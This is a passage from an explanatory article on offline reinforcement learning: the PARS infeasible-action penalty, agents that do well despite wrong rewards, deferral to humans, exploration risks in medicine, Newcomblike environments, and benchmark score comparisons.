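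(Q(s,a) − Q_min)², with Q_min = c · r_min / (1 − γ)

Here r_min is the lowest reward and c is a factor that multiplies all rewards. An estimate that rises at the edge of the data now has to fall somewhere beyond that edge. The penalised actions must be far outside the allowed range, because penalties close to the range also distorted estimates inside it.

PARS also uses layer normalisation and a large c, sometimes 100 or more. Larger rewards make small differences between actions matter more to the loss, so the network learns to distinguish actions more finely. Raising the estimate for a recorded action then has less effect on the estimates for distant actions. Without layer normalisation, the network could produce the larger outputs by rescaling its internal values instead of learning finer distinctions.

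In a small demonstration, the true value of a point was c times its distance from the centre of a square, and the training data covered only a circle in the middle. With layer normalisation and a large c, the estimates were lower outside the circle than inside. A greedy rule would therefore stay within the data and miss the best points, which were in the corners.

PARS suits actions that vary continuously within known limits. It has no obvious equivalent for a choice between separate treatments. Its penalty also would not apply directly to a very low dose for a very ill patient, because that dose is physically possible.

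### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can affect behaviour so strongly that the rewards hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. In many of the datasets, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several datasets for the hopping robot, agents trained on these wrong rewards still stayed upright and moved forward well. These agents often did better than the behaviour policy, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

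Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic method gives very low values to situations outside the data, so the agent learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. In the hopping data, a run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs are mostly successful ones, and the agent has to stay upright to stay within the data.

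Suppose the reversed reward is −0.5 per step and γ = 0.99. Hopping forever would be worth −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50. If the worst possible reward is −1 per step, a pessimistic method could value an unrecorded situation at −100, so entering one looks worse than hopping. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards for this robot, they removed the steps that marked a fall as the end of a run. With those steps included, a fall would have led to a known ending worth 0, which is better than −50.

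The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. In the datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, every run lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot moves. Agents trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than copying. They also did worse than agents with true rewards on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, because these gave them many ways to stay within the data. The training method also mattered. CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking robot.

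This tendency can help with safety. If the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably remain safe. Li and colleagues removed unsafe steps from the data for a set of safety tests and used two ordinary offline methods to train agents on the rest. These agents performed about as well as agents trained with specialised safe methods, though they were often unsafe on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

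The bias could also produce behavior the designer doesn't want. Hospital records often end sooner for patients who recover quickly. If the analyst doesn't mark discharge as a good outcome, a pessimistic method could learn to prolong treatment. The study shows that a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a method estimates rewards well. Li and colleagues recommend testing each method with wrong rewards to see how much of its score comes from the data's bias.

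### Leaving the decision to a person

A decision rule can be designed to abstain when its best option has too little support in the data. One way is to train a network to revert to a cautious default, and another is to require a minimum number of similar records. The fallback has to be a specific action. For a patient with sepsis, "do nothing" means withholding treatment, which may have less support than anything the rule would recommend.

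Deferring to a person helps most when the person knows something the model doesn't. The surgeons who could tell which patients would benefit from an operation achieved an average gain of 7, compared with 4 if everyone got the drug. If each consultation reduces the gain by 1, deferring to them still yields 6. Surgeons who couldn't tell the patients apart would give everyone the drug, so deferring to them would yield only 3. Deferral also produces no data about an untried treatment unless the doctor sometimes uses it.

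### Trying actions to find out

The simplest way to collect new data is ε-greedy exploration. It takes the action with the highest estimated value Q(s,a) with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. A softmax rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T), so it tries actions with higher estimates more often. Lowering the temperature T makes the rule greedier.

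Exploration would solve the two-action problem quickly. If one trial showed that the untried action was worth 2, every later decision would gain 1. But exploration also tries harmful actions. With ten treatments, 10,000 patients and ε = 0.01, about 100 patients would get a random alternative, or about 11 for each of the nine alternatives. If one of those treatments was usually fatal, most of the patients who got it would die unless someone stopped the trial early. Random exploration also rarely tests sequences of alternatives, since three random departures in a row would occur about once in a million attempts.

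An agent can explore more selectively if it prepares for several possibilities. Ni and colleagues tested this with a choice between two actions, repeated 100 times. One action gave a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contained no records of the other. The models in an ensemble made very different predictions about the second action, and the agent trained on all of these models with a memory of its past results. When tested, it tried the unfamiliar action briefly and kept using it if it was better, while a heavily penalised agent never tried it.

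Suppose such an agent needs ten trials to decide. If the new action's average reward is 0.2, the agent averages 0.47 per round instead of 0.50. If the action's average reward is 0.8, the agent averages 0.80. Trying the action looks worthwhile when the worst result is a missed reward, but less so when the first trial could be fatal.

Limited practice can also improve a policy learned from records. After PARS agents trained on fixed data, 300,000 steps of new experience raised their average score on eight simulated mazes from 81.6 to 95.2. In the two largest mazes, scores rose from 66 and 51 to about 86 in both.

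### When the environment responds to the policy

Exploration can mislead a learner if other people respond to its overall policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it chose, so the experiment may show that careful driving is better. If every such car then drives carefully, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it, and careful driving will take longer than the experiment suggested.

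Bell and colleagues model this with rewards that depend on both the action and the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. In one example, the agent can stand firm or yield, and p is the probability that its policy stands firm. Others treat it better when p is high. The average rewards are

stand firm: 10p

yield: 5 + 10p

For any fixed p, yielding earns 5 more than standing firm. But a policy of standing firm with probability p earns p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, so always standing firm earns 10 and always yielding earns 5. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts a person's choice and uses that prediction to decide in advance how much money to put in a box.

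A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. Always yielding is ratifiable, because yielding is the better action when p = 0. Always standing firm is not ratifiable, because yielding occasionally would earn 15 instead of 10 on those occasions.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner that estimates action values becomes greedy over time, and its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, then that policy must be ratifiable. While it mostly stands firm, the learner learns that yielding earns more reward, so it switches, and its reward eventually falls from 10 to 5. A learner that stopped exploring early might have kept the better policy.

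Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each of the two cities with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on this policy because it always favours one action. In a variant where the ratifiable policy chooses one city two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which even these learners never settle.

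More data on individual actions can't solve this problem, because the rewards change with the policy. A decision rule could instead estimate the value of whole policies. For example, a car company could run each driving style in a different city for long enough that local drivers adapt to it. Bell and colleagues mention research on learning such estimates but say it is unclear how practical they are.

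### Matching the remedy to the decision

The main offline methods have published scores on a shared set of simulated robot tasks. Nine datasets involve walking, running or hopping. In six others, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, often by combining parts of different recorded runs. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The averages below combine the separate results reported by Liu and colleagues, by Ni and colleagues, and in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions*.

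| Method | Walking, running and hopping | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all recorded runs | 52 | 17 |
| Copying the best tenth of runs | 74 | 22 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77 | 63 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79 | 59 |
| Budget of 10 or 50 departures | 83 | 66 |
| Lowest estimate from an ensemble (SAC-N) | 93 | 0 |
| Infeasible-action penalty and reward scaling (PARS) | 94 | 89 |
| Long imagined runs without a penalty (Ni and colleagues) | 96 | 29 |

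PARS is the only method here that did very well on both kinds of task. Copying the best tenth of runs nearly matched implicit Q-learning on the first group, so those scores are a poor measure of how well a method evaluates unfamiliar actions, and the mazes are a better test. CQL's maze average is 59 in one paper and 51 in another, so small differences between methods aren't meaningful.

These scores also depend on tuning that many real users couldn't do. Ni and colleagues chose settings by testing the resulting policies in the true environment, which they say is common among researchers. A hospital, for example, can't try ten penalty strengths on patients to find the best one.

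When records come from skilled people and mistakes can do serious harm, as in intensive care, it makes sense to stay close to the recorded actions or use a strong penalty. Ni and colleagues' method without a penalty was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with reasonably good but narrow behaviour, compared with 5 of 7 with similar quality and wider coverage, and 5 of 11 with poor behaviour. Copying past decisions more closely is unlikely to help if those decisions were poor.

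A budget of departures suits long processes that already run fairly well, such as a factory line, because a supervisor can understand and check a limit of ten changes per shift. An infeasible-action penalty suits motors and other controls with known physical limits. Deferral is worthwhile when a person can examine the case and see things that aren't in the records.

Exploration suits frequent decisions where mistakes are minor and reversible, such as which films to recommend. Bell and colleagues point out that even there, people may avoid a video they would enjoy because they expect the system to fill their recommendations with similar ones.
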